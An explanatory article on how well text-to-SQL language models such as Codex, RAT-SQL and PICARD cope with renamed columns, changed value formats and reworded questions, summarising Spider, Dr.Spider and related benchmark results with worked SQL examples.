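# How language models that write SQL hold up when the database, the data format or the dataset changes

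## Translating questions into SQL, and how a test environment can change

Text-to-SQL, which some papers call NL2SQL, is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from relational databases. It would let people who don't know SQL get data from a database without asking an analyst. The right query depends on the database as much as on the question, so a system that does well on one database can do badly on another.

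A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as a student or a flight, and each column holds one kind of fact about it. Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), in *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL*, divide a database into its schema and its content. The schema consists of the tables and columns with their names and types, plus the links between tables. The content is whatever sits in the cells. Here is a database with a single table, `student`:

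| id | full_name | sex | country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claire Dubois | F | France |
| 2 | Inès Laurent | F | France |
| 3 | Anna Weber | F | Germany |
| 4 | Paul Keller | M | Germany |

Someone asks: "How many female students come from France?" The SQL for this is

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM student
WHERE sex = 'F' AND country = 'France';
```

`FROM` names the table, `WHERE` keeps the rows that meet both conditions, and `COUNT(*)` counts them. The answer is 2.

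A text-to-SQL model receives a question and a description of the database, and it returns a query as text, which ordinary database software then runs. The fullest prompts that Chang and Fosler-Lussier tried contain the SQL statements that would create the tables, a few cell values, a one-line instruction to answer in SQLite (a common database program), sometimes a few example questions with their SQL, and finally the new question. Many prompts leave out the cell values and describe only the schema.

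### Five changes to one small database

Each change below is made separately to the original table and keeps the facts the same. The data still include two women from France, so the correct answer is still 2, but the correct query usually changes.

| Change | Correct SQL afterwards | Do the table and column names reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `country` to `nation` | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM student WHERE sex = 'F' AND nation = 'France'` | Yes |
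| Replace `sex` with `is_male` (1 for yes, 0 for no) | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM student WHERE is_male = 0 AND country = 'France'` | Partly |
| Store "FR" for "France" | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM student WHERE sex = 'F' AND country = 'FR'` | No |
| Move `country` to a second table, `origin(student_id, country)` | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM student JOIN origin ON student.id = origin.student_id WHERE student.sex = 'F' AND origin.country = 'France'` | Yes, though the model must infer the link |
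| Ask instead "How many French women are enrolled?" | The original query | The schema has not changed |

If the prompt lists only table and column names, it includes the renamed column, and the model has to connect France with `nation`. It also includes the second table, but the query now needs a join, which pairs each student with the matching row of `origin`. Database designers can declare such a link as a foreign key, a column whose values point to rows of another table, and a prompt can include the declaration. When Chang and Fosler-Lussier added foreign keys to a bare list of columns, the share of correct answers rose from 71.8% to 73.1% for Codex, OpenAI's language model for code, and from 69.1% to 71.2% for ChatGPT.

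The model has the yes/no column's name but not its values. From the name, it has to work out that "female" now means "not male". The database could store "no" as 0, "no" or "F" for false. If it uses "F", a model that kept the old condition and wrote `is_male = 'F'` would be right by luck. The same condition matches nobody if the column contains 0 and 1.

The schema doesn't show that France is stored as "FR". A query that looks for "France" runs without an error and returns 0, and the person who asked has no reason to doubt the result. Chang and Fosler-Lussier give a similar example, "American student", which needs "USA" or "The United States of America" depending on what the country column contains. Including three distinct values from each column in the prompt raised Codex's score from 73.1% to 75.7% and ChatGPT's from 71.7% to 73.6%. The sample doesn't have to include the value in the question,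 since "DE" and "IT" would be enough to show that the column uses two-letter codes. Presentation also mattered. When the prompt showed three rows of each table as `INSERT` statements, Codex scored 71.9%, lower than with no values.

Worked examples from the same database could not fully replace the cell values. With 16 examples in the prompt, declaring foreign keys no longer helped Codex and helped ChatGPT by only half a point, which suggests that the models learned how the tables link from the example queries. Showing values still helped, by 1.3 points for Codex and 1.9 for ChatGPT. It probably helps more than that on a question like the one about France, because these averages include many questions that don't require matching stored text or that already word it the way the database does.

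The reworded question is difficult for another reason. Nothing is hidden, but the model has to match "French" to "France", "women" to "F" and "enrolled" to the table `student`. Researchers call matching words to tables, columns and values "schema linking".

A change to the database affects a query only if the query uses the part that changed. Splitting `full_name` into a first and a last name doesn't affect the query that counts French women, but the query for "Which country does Claire Dubois come from?" would now need two conditions instead of one. *Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of controlled changes, includes splits like this, as well as the changes from `country` to `nation` and from `sex` to `is_male`.

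A test environment consists of databases, questions and queries. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interleaving Pre-Trained Language Models and Large Language Models for Zero-Shot NL2SQL Generation* that any of the three can differ from what a model was trained on. The student example has so far covered changes in the database and the questions. The question "Which countries have more female students than France?" illustrates a change in the queries. It uses the same database and vocabulary as before, but the natural SQL for it places one query inside another, and a model trained on few nested queries may fail on it.

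### Fine-tuned models, prompted models and two meanings of "zero-shot"

Developers build text-to-SQL systems in two main ways. They can train a general language model further on thousands of pairs of questions and SQL queries, which produces a fine-tuned model. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They can also use a prompted model, in which the weights stay fixed and the input contains everything specific to the task.

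Gu and colleagues link this distinction to model size. They contrast models such as BERT and T5, which an ordinary user can host and tune, with ChatGPT and GPT-4, which users reach through a web service. That described common practice in 2023, but someone with enough hardware can fine-tune a very large model, so it is safer to go by whether the weights changed.

The literature uses the term "zero-shot" in two senses. In *Grounded Adaptation for Zero-shot Executable Semantic Parsing* (Zhong, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), it means that the system has no labelled examples from the test environment. For example, a system trained on a university's database might have to work on a sales database for which nobody has written any training pairs. Gu and colleagues use the word in the same way, but Chang and Fosler-Lussier use it to mean that the prompt contains no worked examples.

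A model can be zero-shot in one sense but not the other. A model fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs from other databases and then tested on `student` is zero-shot in the first sense. A prompt with three worked examples about flights, followed by the question about French women, is also zero-shot in the first sense but few-shot in the second. A model fine-tuned on pairs written for `student` and prompted without examples is zero-shot only in the second sense. Two "zero-shot" scores from different papers may therefore measure different things.

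### Spider, and the words its questions share with its databases

Much of the research on changed test environments starts from Spider, a dataset that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built to test models on databases absent from the training data. Earlier datasets with complex queries each covered one database, and the same SQL query typically appeared in both training and test data, with four to ten wordings of the question it answered. Systems scored above 80% on some of these datasets, but they could do so by memorizing the queries and choosing the one that matched the question.

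Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours on Spider. They wrote 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases from 138 domains, including colleges, clubs and television shows. The training set has 7,000 questions on 140 databases, the development set has 1,034 on 20, and the test set has 2,147 on 40. Some papers give 8,659 training questions because Yu and colleagues added 1,659 from six older datasets. Most of the studies from 2020 to 2023 appeared before the test set was public, so they usually report results on the development set.

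No database appears in more than one part, which made the task much harder for the systems of the time. Yu and colleagues also tried a random split, in which questions about the same database could appear in both the training and test data. TypeSQL, the best system on the random split, got 33.0% of the test queries right there and 8.2% on the split by database.

The test databases are new, but the phrasing of the questions about them is much less so because of how the students wrote them. They worked with the schema and cell contents open, and avoided vague questions and any that needed outside knowledge, such as the fact that "reports to John" refers to a manager. They also spelled out abbreviated column names, turning "stu_id" into "student id". Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation*, show the effect with a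 driving school's database. A person would ask "How long did Rylan Goodwin's lesson last?" In Spider's style, the same question names the columns one after another: what is the total lesson time of the customer whose first name is Rylan and whose last name is Goodwin?

In *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020) counted the questions that explicitly mention every column the reference query compares with a value. In Spider's development set, 39.2% do. The figure is 3.9% in GeoQuery, an older set of questions about American geography, and zero in ATIS, a set about flights. "How many female students come from France?" would not count, since it mentions neither `sex` nor `country`. "How many students have sex F and country France?" would count, and a model could answer it largely by copying words from the question into the query.

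*Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models work by copying schema words from the question. Four graduate students replaced schema words in 5,672 Spider questions with common synonyms, such as "nation" for "country", and left the correct SQL unchanged. They did not choose the synonyms to make any particular model fail. RAT-SQL with BERT, a strong fine-tuned system at the time, scored 69.7% on the original development questions and 48.2% on the reworded ones. These scores count queries whose clauses match the reference, ignoring the values in them.

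A second experiment in the same paper strengthens the copying explanation. Gan and colleagues gave each table and column several alternative names. When one of these appeared in the question, they substituted it for the original name in the model's input. With no further training, RAT-SQL recovered to 62.6%. This is a best case, because the alternative names included the exact synonyms used in the test, but it suggests that much of the loss came from failures to match words rather than from the structure of the SQL. The result is for 2021 models and may not hold for later ones. It is also almost entirely about table and column names. Only 27 of the modified questions had a changed word for a cell value, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases like "France" and "FR".

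### Measuring accuracy before and after a change

Scoring a model requires a reference query for each question, known as the gold SQL. One method compares the predicted query with the gold SQL clause by clause, but this is too strict because a question often has several correct queries. For example, a query with `NOT IN` can return the same rows as one with `EXCEPT`. Most studies of robustness therefore use execution accuracy, which runs both queries on the test database and counts the prediction as correct if the results agree.

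This has a weakness of its own, and the table at the start of the section happens to illustrate it. Suppose the model forgets the condition on sex:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM student WHERE country = 'France';
```

Both students from France are women, so this query also returns 2 and passes. If the table included one Frenchman as well, the query would return 3, while the gold SQL would still return 2. A wrong query can also pass when the correct result is empty or zero. For example, if no students came from France, a query with the country's name misspelled would pass.

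Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured how often this happens. They made wrong variants of each gold query with small changes, such as dropping a condition or turning "at least 34" into "more than 34". Then they generated up to 1,000 random databases per schema and kept a small set on which the variants gave different results from the gold query. A prediction counts as correct only if it agrees with the gold SQL on every database in the set. Across 21 systems submitted to Spider, checking on the original database alone passed wrong queries for 6.5% of the questions on average, and for 11.0% of the hardest ones. The 6.5% is for systems from 2020 and may not hold for current ones. *Spider* (2018) made this stricter test its official measure from 15 November 2020, according to the changelog in its code repository, but many later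 papers still report execution accuracy on one database.

Measuring robustness takes two test sets, one with the original items and one with the changed items. *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (Zhuo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports three measures. Standard accuracy is execution accuracy on the original items, and perturbed accuracy is execution accuracy on the changed ones. Robust accuracy is the share of items the model got right before the change that it still gets right afterwards. (One sentence in the paper instead describes the share it no longer gets right, but the paper's formula matches the definition given here.) Chang and colleagues use the same three measures but call them pre-perturbation accuracy, post-perturbation accuracy and relative robustness accuracy.

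Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first on the original database and then on a changed one:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Standard accuracy is 80% and perturbed accuracy is 60%, a fall of 20 percentage points, or 25% of the starting level (20/80). Papers differ in which of these two figures they call the "drop"; Chang and colleagues give the relative fall. Robust accuracy is 54/80, or 67.5%.

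Robust accuracy is lower than the 75% one might expect from a relative fall of 25%, because the change broke 26 answers and corrected six others, while the totals show only the net loss of 20. Robust accuracy can't be calculated from the totals alone. With 80 of 100 questions right before the change and 60 right after, between 40 and 60 must be right both times, so robust accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 75%.

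Robust accuracy can also make a weak model look good. A model that answers only ten questions correctly before the change, and nine of those correctly afterwards, scores 90%. That is far above the model in the table, yet the model is of little use. Robust accuracy therefore means little without standard accuracy beside it. It also counts wrong queries that happen to return the right result. If the model omits the condition on sex both before and after `country` is renamed `nation`, both queries return 2 because the table still holds the same four students, and the evaluator records a robust answer.

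## Codex on unfamiliar databases without fine-tuning

Codex was a family of language models for writing code, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe the research version, which they made by further training models from the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's general language models, on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. OpenAI offered outside users different versions, whose training data, according to OpenAI (2021), included ordinary text and billions of lines of public source code. For text-to-SQL, Codex counts as a prompted model because this extra training was on code in general, not on pairs of questions and SQL queries.

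OpenAI withdrew Codex in stages. Its *Deprecations* list dates the announcement to 20 March 2023 and the shutdown to 23 March. After complaints, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised researchers continued access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). One model, code-davinci-002, was still running that June, and OpenAI later set its shutdown for 4 January 2024. On Microsoft's Azure service, existing installations could keep running until 5 July 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. Outside researchers can therefore no longer rerun the experiments below on the same model. The current product called Codex is a software engineering agent launched in May 2025. Its first model was a version of o3, a much later system, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025).

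Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022), in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested how well Codex could write SQL for Spider's databases without fine-tuning on Spider. They ran two sizes of Codex (cushman and the larger davinci) and four sizes of GPT-3 on the development set, and compared the results with published scores for fine-tuned models.

### From the bare question to tables with sample rows

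Every prompt ended with the question and the word `SELECT`, and the model continued the text from there. The prompts differed in how much of the database they included. These are the scores for the davinci version of Codex:

| Database information in the prompt | Queries that ran | Execution accuracy | Test-suite accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| Table and column names in a comment | 83.8% | 56.8% | 47.5% |
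| Column names and three rows per table | 85.8% | 60.3% | 52.2% |
| `CREATE TABLE` statements | 89.8% | 59.9% | 50.0% |
| `CREATE TABLE` and one row per table | 92.5% | 64.8% | 53.7% |
| `CREATE TABLE` and three rows | 91.6% | 67.0% | 55.1% |
| `CREATE TABLE` and ten rows | 91.2% | 63.3% | 52.4% |

The paper's text gives a test-suite accuracy of 56.5% for the best prompt, but all its tables give 55.1%. Test-suite accuracy, proposed by Zhong, Yu and Klein, is the stricter measure because it checks each query on several databases.

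For the student database of the previous section, a prompt of the best kind looks like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE student(
  id int primary key,
  full_name text,
  sex text,
  country text)
/*
3 example rows:
SELECT * FROM student LIMIT 3;
id  full_name      sex  country
1   Claire Dubois  F    France
2   Inès Laurent   F    France
3   Anna Weber     F    Germany
*/

-- Using valid SQLite, answer the following questions for the tables provided above.
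-- How many female students come from France?
SELECT
```

With only the last three lines, Codex would have to guess the names of the table and its columns. The few questions it answered correctly without the schema probably had wording that happened to match it. The `CREATE TABLE` statement supplies the names and data types. If `country` were in a second table, `origin`, another statement would list that table's columns and the foreign key linking it to `student`.

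The rows also show how values are written, here "France" rather than "FR" and "F" rather than "female". Because the developer builds the prompt from the database when the model is used, a change in the database also changes the prompt, without retraining. But three rows can miss some values. All the students above are women, so the model would still have to guess "M" to answer a question about men.

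Adding three rows to the `CREATE TABLE` statements raised execution accuracy by 7.1 points. Rajkumar and colleagues did not break this gain down by type of question, so value formats are a plausible but untested explanation. With the smaller cushman model, one row per table added only 1.6 points of execution accuracy and did not improve the test-suite measure. Three rows beat one or five by only about two points, or some 20 questions. The 67% is the best result from eleven prompts scored on the same questions, so a new set of questions might well give a slightly lower figure.

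### Codex against models fine-tuned on Spider

| Model | Tuned on Spider? | Execution accuracy | Test-suite accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | No | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3 curie | Yes | 51.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-3 davinci | No | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| Codex davinci, best prompt | No | 67.0% | 55.1% |
| T5-base | Yes | 57.9% | 54.5% |
| T5-large | Yes | 67.2% | 61.4% |
| T5-3B with PICARD | Yes | 79.1% | 71.7% |

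T5 is a family of language models that predates Codex, and PICARD is a method that constrains a model's output to valid SQL. T5-3B with PICARD held the record on Spider at the time.

Training on code seems to have helped a great deal. With the same prompt of `CREATE TABLE` statements and no rows, GPT-3 davinci scored 26.3% and Codex davinci 59.9%. Rajkumar and colleagues presume the two had the same number of parameters, though OpenAI had not published the sizes. Within Codex, size made little difference, and the smaller cushman model did slightly better than davinci with that prompt. The larger model's main advantage may have been its longer input limit, since only davinci could fit `CREATE TABLE` statements with more than one row per table.

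How Codex compares with T5 depends on the measure. On execution accuracy, Codex matched T5-large and beat T5-base by nine points. On test-suite accuracy, it was six points behind T5-large and barely ahead of T5-base. Many of its queries gave the expected result on Spider's own database but not on the test suite's other databases. Some were wrong and had passed by luck. Others probably followed a different but reasonable reading of the question, which a model tuned on Spider would have learned to avoid.

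### Wrong queries and acceptable ones

Rajkumar and colleagues randomly sampled 100 Codex davinci queries that ran but failed the test-suite check. An annotator judged 69 of them wrong and 31 acceptable.

Fourteen of the wrong queries were what the paper calls shortcuts, in which Codex replaced a condition from the question with a stored value or a fact from its training. Asked how many car models the American Motor Company had made, it wrote `Maker = 1` instead of looking up the company's name. Asked about Alton airport, it filtered on the airport code "ALN". Sample rows can prevent errors, but they can also cause errors of this kind. In the student example, they contain Claire Dubois's id, so a shortcut for "Which country does Claire Dubois come from?" would be `WHERE id = 1`. That query is correct only if her id is 1, which may not hold in another copy of the table.

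Four more queries grouped rows by a name instead of a unique key. To find makers with more than three car models, Codex grouped by the maker's full name, which would merge two companies with the same name. The other 51 queries were mixed. One question asked about cars with eight cylinders or built before 1980, but Codex joined the conditions with `AND`. Another asked which countries have English or Dutch as an official language, but the query left out both languages.

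The 31 acceptable queries mostly broke a convention of the dataset:

- Eight returned an extra column. Asked to list conductors by years of work, Codex returned the years along with the names.
- Five chose a different column to identify something, for example an airline's id where the gold SQL has its name.
- Four treated ties differently. For the country with the lowest population, the gold SQL sorts the countries and keeps one, while the query by Codex returns every country that shares the minimum.
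- Fourteen differed in other ways. One question asked for Asian countries with a population "larger than that of any country in Africa". The gold SQL takes "any" to mean at least one African country, and Codex took it to mean all of them.

Codex sometimes writes a better query than the gold SQL. To list the first names and ages of students who have a pet, the gold query removes duplicates, so two students with the same first name and age would appear as one. Codex's query keeps both.

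The acceptable queries make up an estimated 11.3% of all predictions on the development set. Counting them as correct would raise test-suite accuracy from 55.1% to about 66%. This estimate is rough because the figure of 31 comes from a sample of 100, which leaves a margin of about nine points either way. It also can't be compared with the 71.7% for T5-3B with PICARD, because nobody rejudged that model's failures in the same way.

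A further 8.4% of all predictions did not run. More than half of these used a column that did not exist, even though the prompt listed every column.

### Examples in the prompt against training on the same examples

Prompting without examples leaves the model to guess a dataset's conventions. Rajkumar and colleagues therefore tested whether a few examples would help, and whether Codex would make better use of them than a fine-tuned model. They used two datasets that each cover a single database. GeoQuery has questions about American geography, such as which states border Iowa, and its database has seven tables, including ones for states, cities and rivers. Scholar has questions about academic papers, with longer queries and a more complex schema. GeoQuery has 549 training examples and Scholar has 499.

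The comparison model was T5-3B, already fine-tuned on Spider and then fine-tuned further on the new examples. Codex received the same examples in its prompt, after the schema and sample rows. Its input limit allowed up to 40 examples for GeoQuery and 10 for Scholar.

With no examples from the new dataset, both sizes of Codex beat T5 on GeoQuery, but T5 was ahead on Scholar. Codex overtook T5 on Scholar with five or ten examples, and Codex davinci stayed well ahead on GeoQuery with up to 40 examples. GPT-3 davinci did poorly on GeoQuery even with examples, so a large model and a few examples were not enough. With the complete training sets, T5 reached 85.7% on GeoQuery and 87.2% on Scholar, so someone with several hundred labelled pairs had good reason to fine-tune.

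One of the ten GeoQuery examples in the prompt asked which states border Missouri. When the test question asked the same about Iowa, Codex repeated the example's query with the state changed. It also copied odd table aliases such as `STATEalias0`, stopped adding an extra column, and switched to the dataset's way of finding a minimum. Rajkumar and colleagues describe these cases as cherry-picked, but the cases show that Codex can pick up a dataset's query conventions from examples, as well as information about its database.

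The set-up favoured such copying. Rajkumar and colleagues grouped the training queries into templates, so that queries in the same group shared a structure and differed in details such as the state's name. They then took one random example from each of the most common templates. Finding those templates requires the whole labelled training set, which someone with only ten examples would not have. The two models also differed in more than how they used the examples, because Codex davinci was probably many times larger than T5-3B and had far more training on code. A fine-tuned Codex would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper leaves that test to future work.

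### Unfamiliar databases, but no controlled change

The Spider results show that a model can use a schema given in the prompt without being tuned on the dataset. It is less certain how unfamiliar the databases were. Spider dates from 2018, before Chen and colleagues collected their Python files in May 2020, and its development set was on GitHub. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) points out that outsiders did not know what the public Codex models were trained on. Rajkumar and colleagues gave Codex fragments of the file containing Spider's questions and answers, and it failed to continue them. Its low score on questions without a schema also suggests that it had not memorized the answers. Neither check rules out some familiarity with the databases themselves, and both cover only Spider, although GeoQuery and Scholar are also older public datasets.

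The study's only test of reworded questions uses Spider-Realistic, a subset of the development questions from which Deng and colleagues removed the column names. The best prompt scored 60.2% on execution accuracy and 42.9% on the test-suite measure, down from 67.0% and 55.1% on the full development set. The paper gives no score for the same subset in its original wording, so part of the drop may be due to a harder selection of questions.

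Rajkumar and colleagues did not alter any database, for example by renaming a column, splitting a table or replacing "France" with "FR", so they could not compare answers to the same question before and after a change. The 67% is therefore standard accuracy, and robust accuracy can't be calculated from it. The sample rows should help when a value format changes, but testing that requires two versions of the same database.

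## Renamed columns and changed value formats in Dr.Spider

Chang and colleagues built Dr.Spider to compare a model's answers before and after a controlled change. They made about 15,000 pairs from Spider's development set, each consisting of an original test item and a changed version. The pairs form 17 test sets. Three change the database, nine reword the question, and five change the query along with a word or number in the question.

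Earlier tests were narrower than Dr.Spider. Spider-Syn (Gan and colleagues) and Spider-Realistic (Deng and colleagues) only reword questions. ADVETA (Pi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changes tables, for example by replacing as many column names as possible with synonyms, but leaves the questions alone. Ma and Wang (2021) tried eight kinds of database change, including different formats for the same data, but they only altered columns that neither the question nor the query mentioned. Models lost just 2.5 points on average. Such a test might split `full_name` in the student table and then ask how many women come from France. Dr.Spider's database sets, by contrast, contain only items whose gold SQL uses a changed column.

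### Three changes to the database

The first set renames columns with synonyms, such as `nation` for `country`. For each database, Chang and colleagues renamed randomly chosen columns using synonyms from ADVETA, and a program made the same replacements in the gold SQL. They repeated the random selection five times and removed duplicates, which left 2,619 pairs. The second set, of 2,853 pairs, was made the same way but with abbreviations, such as `rank_pts` for `ranking_points`. Neither set changes the values in the cells.

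The third set, content equivalence, replaces a column's name and its contents with one or more columns that hold the same information. Experts suggested the replacements column by column, and a program then adapted the queries. This set has only 382 pairs. These examples show how the gold SQL changes:

| Change | Gold SQL before | Gold SQL after |
|---|---|---|
| `country` becomes `nation` | `WHERE country = 'France'` | `WHERE nation = 'France'` |
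| `ranking_points` becomes `rank_pts` | `ORDER BY ranking_points` | `ORDER BY rank_pts` |
| `age` becomes `birthyear` | `ORDER BY age LIMIT 1` | `ORDER BY birthyear DESC LIMIT 1` |
| `name` becomes `first_name` and `last_name` | `SELECT name` | `SELECT first_name, last_name` |
| `pettype` becomes `is_dog` and `is_cat` | `WHERE pettype = 'dog'` | `WHERE is_dog = True` |

For the first two changes, a model only has to recognize the new name. For the others, it has to work out how the new column affects the query. When `birthyear` replaces `age`, a query for the youngest singer has to reverse its sort order with `DESC`, because the youngest singer has the lowest age but the latest year of birth. A model that only changed the column name would return the oldest singer.

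The set also contains conversions in the other direction, from a yes/no column such as `is_male` to a text column for gender. It doesn't contain changes to only the spelling of a column's values, such as storing "France" as "FR". Chang and colleagues removed items whose new gold SQL would have needed grammar not seen before, so some of the harder conversions may be missing.

### Nine ways to reword a question and five ways to change a query

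Spider's questions come from students who had the schema in front of them. To get more natural wording, Chang and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rephrase 100 of the questions. The workers read a short description of each database instead of its schema. They produced 500 new versions, but only 270 kept the original meaning. The researchers sorted these by the kind of word that had changed, which gave nine categories:

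| What changes in the question | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A word for an SQL operation | 953 | "the highest number of flights" → "the most flights" |
| An SQL operation becomes implicit | 399 | "the number of singers" → "how many singers" |
| A word for a column | 563 | "whose hometown is" → "born in" |
| The opening phrase implies the column | 579 | "the name of teachers" → "which teachers" |
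| A description implies the column | 119 | "the greatest number of years" → "the longest" |
| A value implies the column | 304 | "own cats as pets" → "own cats" |
| A word for a stored value | 506 | "USA" → "US" |
| Several of these at once | 1,351 | "students who are older than 20" → "students over 20" |
| None of these | 2,819 | "What is the average age" → "Show me your data on the average age" |

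OPT-66B, an open language model from Meta, then reworded the questions. For each category, it received five human examples and wrote 20 versions of every question. Automatic filters removed versions that seemed to change the meaning or fell outside the category. Three annotators who knew SQL checked the rest and accepted 63% of them. At most five versions of a question remained in each set.

In the five query sets, the correct answer changes too. These sets replace "more than one" with "at least one", reverse the sort order, change how many results to return, or swap a stored text or number for another, such as France for the Netherlands. The rest of the wording stays as close to the original as possible. These sets therefore test whether a model notices small changes that matter, unlike the other twelve, which test whether it can ignore changes that don't affect the facts.

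### How much the fine-tuned models lost

Chang and colleagues tested several models fine-tuned on Spider's training set. RAT-SQL takes the question and the schema together as input, along with explicit links between them, such as which column belongs to which table and which question words match a column name. It then builds the query from the top of its syntax tree down. PICARD parses the query as the model generates it and blocks any continuation that can't lead to valid SQL. Chang and colleagues ran it on a T5-3B model that also receives stored values matching the question. The table gives standard accuracy followed by perturbed accuracy, in percent.

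| Test set | RAT-SQL | T5-3B | PICARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns renamed with synonyms | 65.7 → 45.4 | 64.2 → 41.6 | 73.0 → 56.5 |
| Columns renamed with abbreviations | 67.0 → 44.2 | 66.0 → 50.7 | 74.9 → 64.7 |
| Content equivalence | 79.8 → 12.0 | 78.3 → 36.4 | 88.7 → 43.7 |
| Average of 9 question sets | 70.2 → 50.7 | 68.2 → 54.9 | 76.0 → 65.0 |
| Average of 5 query sets | 68.8 → 62.4 | 70.9 → 69.5 | 76.3 → 74.0 |
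| Average of all 17 sets | 69.9 → 51.2 | 69.2 → 57.1 | 76.6 → 65.9 |

Content equivalence lowered accuracy by far the most. PICARD answered 339 of the 382 questions in that set correctly before the change and 167 after it. Its robust accuracy was 49.3%, which means that all 167 were among the 339 it had answered correctly before. RAT-SQL went from 305 correct answers to 46.

The overall averages understate the effect of database changes because each of the 17 sets counts equally and only three of them change the database. PICARD's overall average falls from 76.6% to 65.9%, a relative drop of 14%. On content equivalence alone, the relative drop is 50.7%.

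In a few example predictions, PICARD handled some changes correctly and failed on others. When `age` became `birthyear` in a table of singers, it still sorted by `age`, which was no longer in the table. In a table of pets, it handled the same conversion correctly, including the reversed sort order. It also returned both new columns when `name` was split into a first and a last name. But when the type of pet became a yes/no column, it wrote `is_dog = 'D'`, which uses the right column but not a yes/no value.

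The query sets caused less trouble, with one odd exception in how PICARD handled changed numbers. On a tennis database, PICARD correctly answered a question about the "3 youngest winners", where the gold SQL sorts by age and keeps three rows. When the number changed to eight, its query selected winners whose age was 8. Across the 131 pairs that change the number of rows to return, PICARD lost eight of its 109 correct answers, while the plain T5-3B model lost none. The difference is only a few questions, but one possible reason is that PICARD's version of T5 searches the stored values for words from the question, and a bare number can match a cell by accident.

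### Why matching stored values helps only up to a point

Many text-to-SQL systems search the database for text that also appears in the question. If the question is about students from France and the column `country` contains "France", these systems add that value beside the column's name in the model's input. The input then shows which column the condition belongs to and how the value is spelled in the database.

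If the cells contain "FR", the search finds nothing. The model sees `country` with no value beside it and will probably copy "France" from the question. The same thing can happen when the database is unchanged but the user chooses another word. In the set where the questions reword stored values, PICARD fell from 72.5% to 53.0% and RAT-SQL from 62.3% to 18.6%. For PICARD, this was the largest relative drop among the nine question sets.

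Chang and colleagues measured the effect by running T5-3B with and without value matching. These are the robust accuracies:

| Test set | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|
| A value implies the column | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| Reworded values | 52.5% | 63.7% |
| The opening phrase implies the column | 74.5% | 71.9% |
| A description implies the column | 89.1% | 83.1% |
| Content equivalence | 44.1% | 46.1% |

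(For reworded values, the paper's text gives 35.8 and 46.1 as the robust accuracies. Those are close to the perturbed accuracies, and its detailed table has the figures above.)

Matching helped when the question contained a value but not the name of its column. For example, "own cats" is enough to find the right column if a cell contains "cat". Matching helped slightly more with reworded values, presumably because some of the new words were still similar enough to the stored ones to match. On these questions, the gain came from the values in the queries. When the researchers compared the queries clause by clause and ignored values, matching slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 67.2% to 66.2%.

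They suspect that the model comes to rely on a match to choose the column and then chooses badly when there is none. A one-point difference is weak evidence for that. The losses in the third and fourth rows fit this explanation better, although the fourth is based on about 60 questions that each model had answered correctly.

Matching made little difference for content equivalence, because once `pettype` has become `is_dog`, no cell contains the word "dog" to match.

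A larger model helped with new names but not much with new formats. Average robust accuracy rose from 66.9% for T5-base to 76.4% for T5-large and 78.5% for T5-3B. From T5-large to T5-3B, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 72.0% on abbreviated columns, but only from 44.0% to 44.1% on content equivalence.

The order in which a model builds its query may matter too. Chang and colleagues compared two models with the same encoder, the part that reads the question and the schema. GraPPa builds the query from the top down, like RAT-SQL, while SmBoP starts with the smallest pieces, such as columns and values. The researchers conclude that SmBoP's approach copes better with changed databases. Nearly all of its advantage comes from content equivalence, the smallest of the three database sets, where SmBoP scored 34.0% after the change and GraPPa 5.2%, again ignoring values. On columns renamed with synonyms,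 both scored 49.4%.

### Codex with three sample rows

In the appendix to the Dr.Spider paper, Chang and colleagues also report results for Codex, using the best prompt found by Rajkumar and colleagues, which has `CREATE TABLE` statements and three sample rows per table. Codex scored 74.0% on the original development set, seven points more than in the earlier study. Chang and colleagues don't explain the difference or say which version of the davinci model they used.

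| Test set | Codex before and after | Codex robust accuracy | PICARD robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns renamed with synonyms | 68.9 → 62.0 | 84.6 | 74.6 |
| Columns renamed with abbreviations | 70.2 → 68.6 | 92.8 | 83.0 |
| Content equivalence | 78.8 → 51.6 | 62.5 | 49.3 |
| Reworded values | 72.1 → 59.9 | 78.6 | 69.2 |
| The opening phrase implies the column | 80.8 → 51.1 | 60.9 | 73.0 |
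| A description implies the column | 68.9 → 46.2 | 64.6 | 82.9 |
| Average of 9 question sets | 75.3 → 60.8 | 77.3 | 82.0 |
| Average of 5 query sets | 74.6 → 73.1 | 91.6 | 93.3 |
| Average of all 17 sets | 74.6 → 64.4 | 81.9 | 83.0 |

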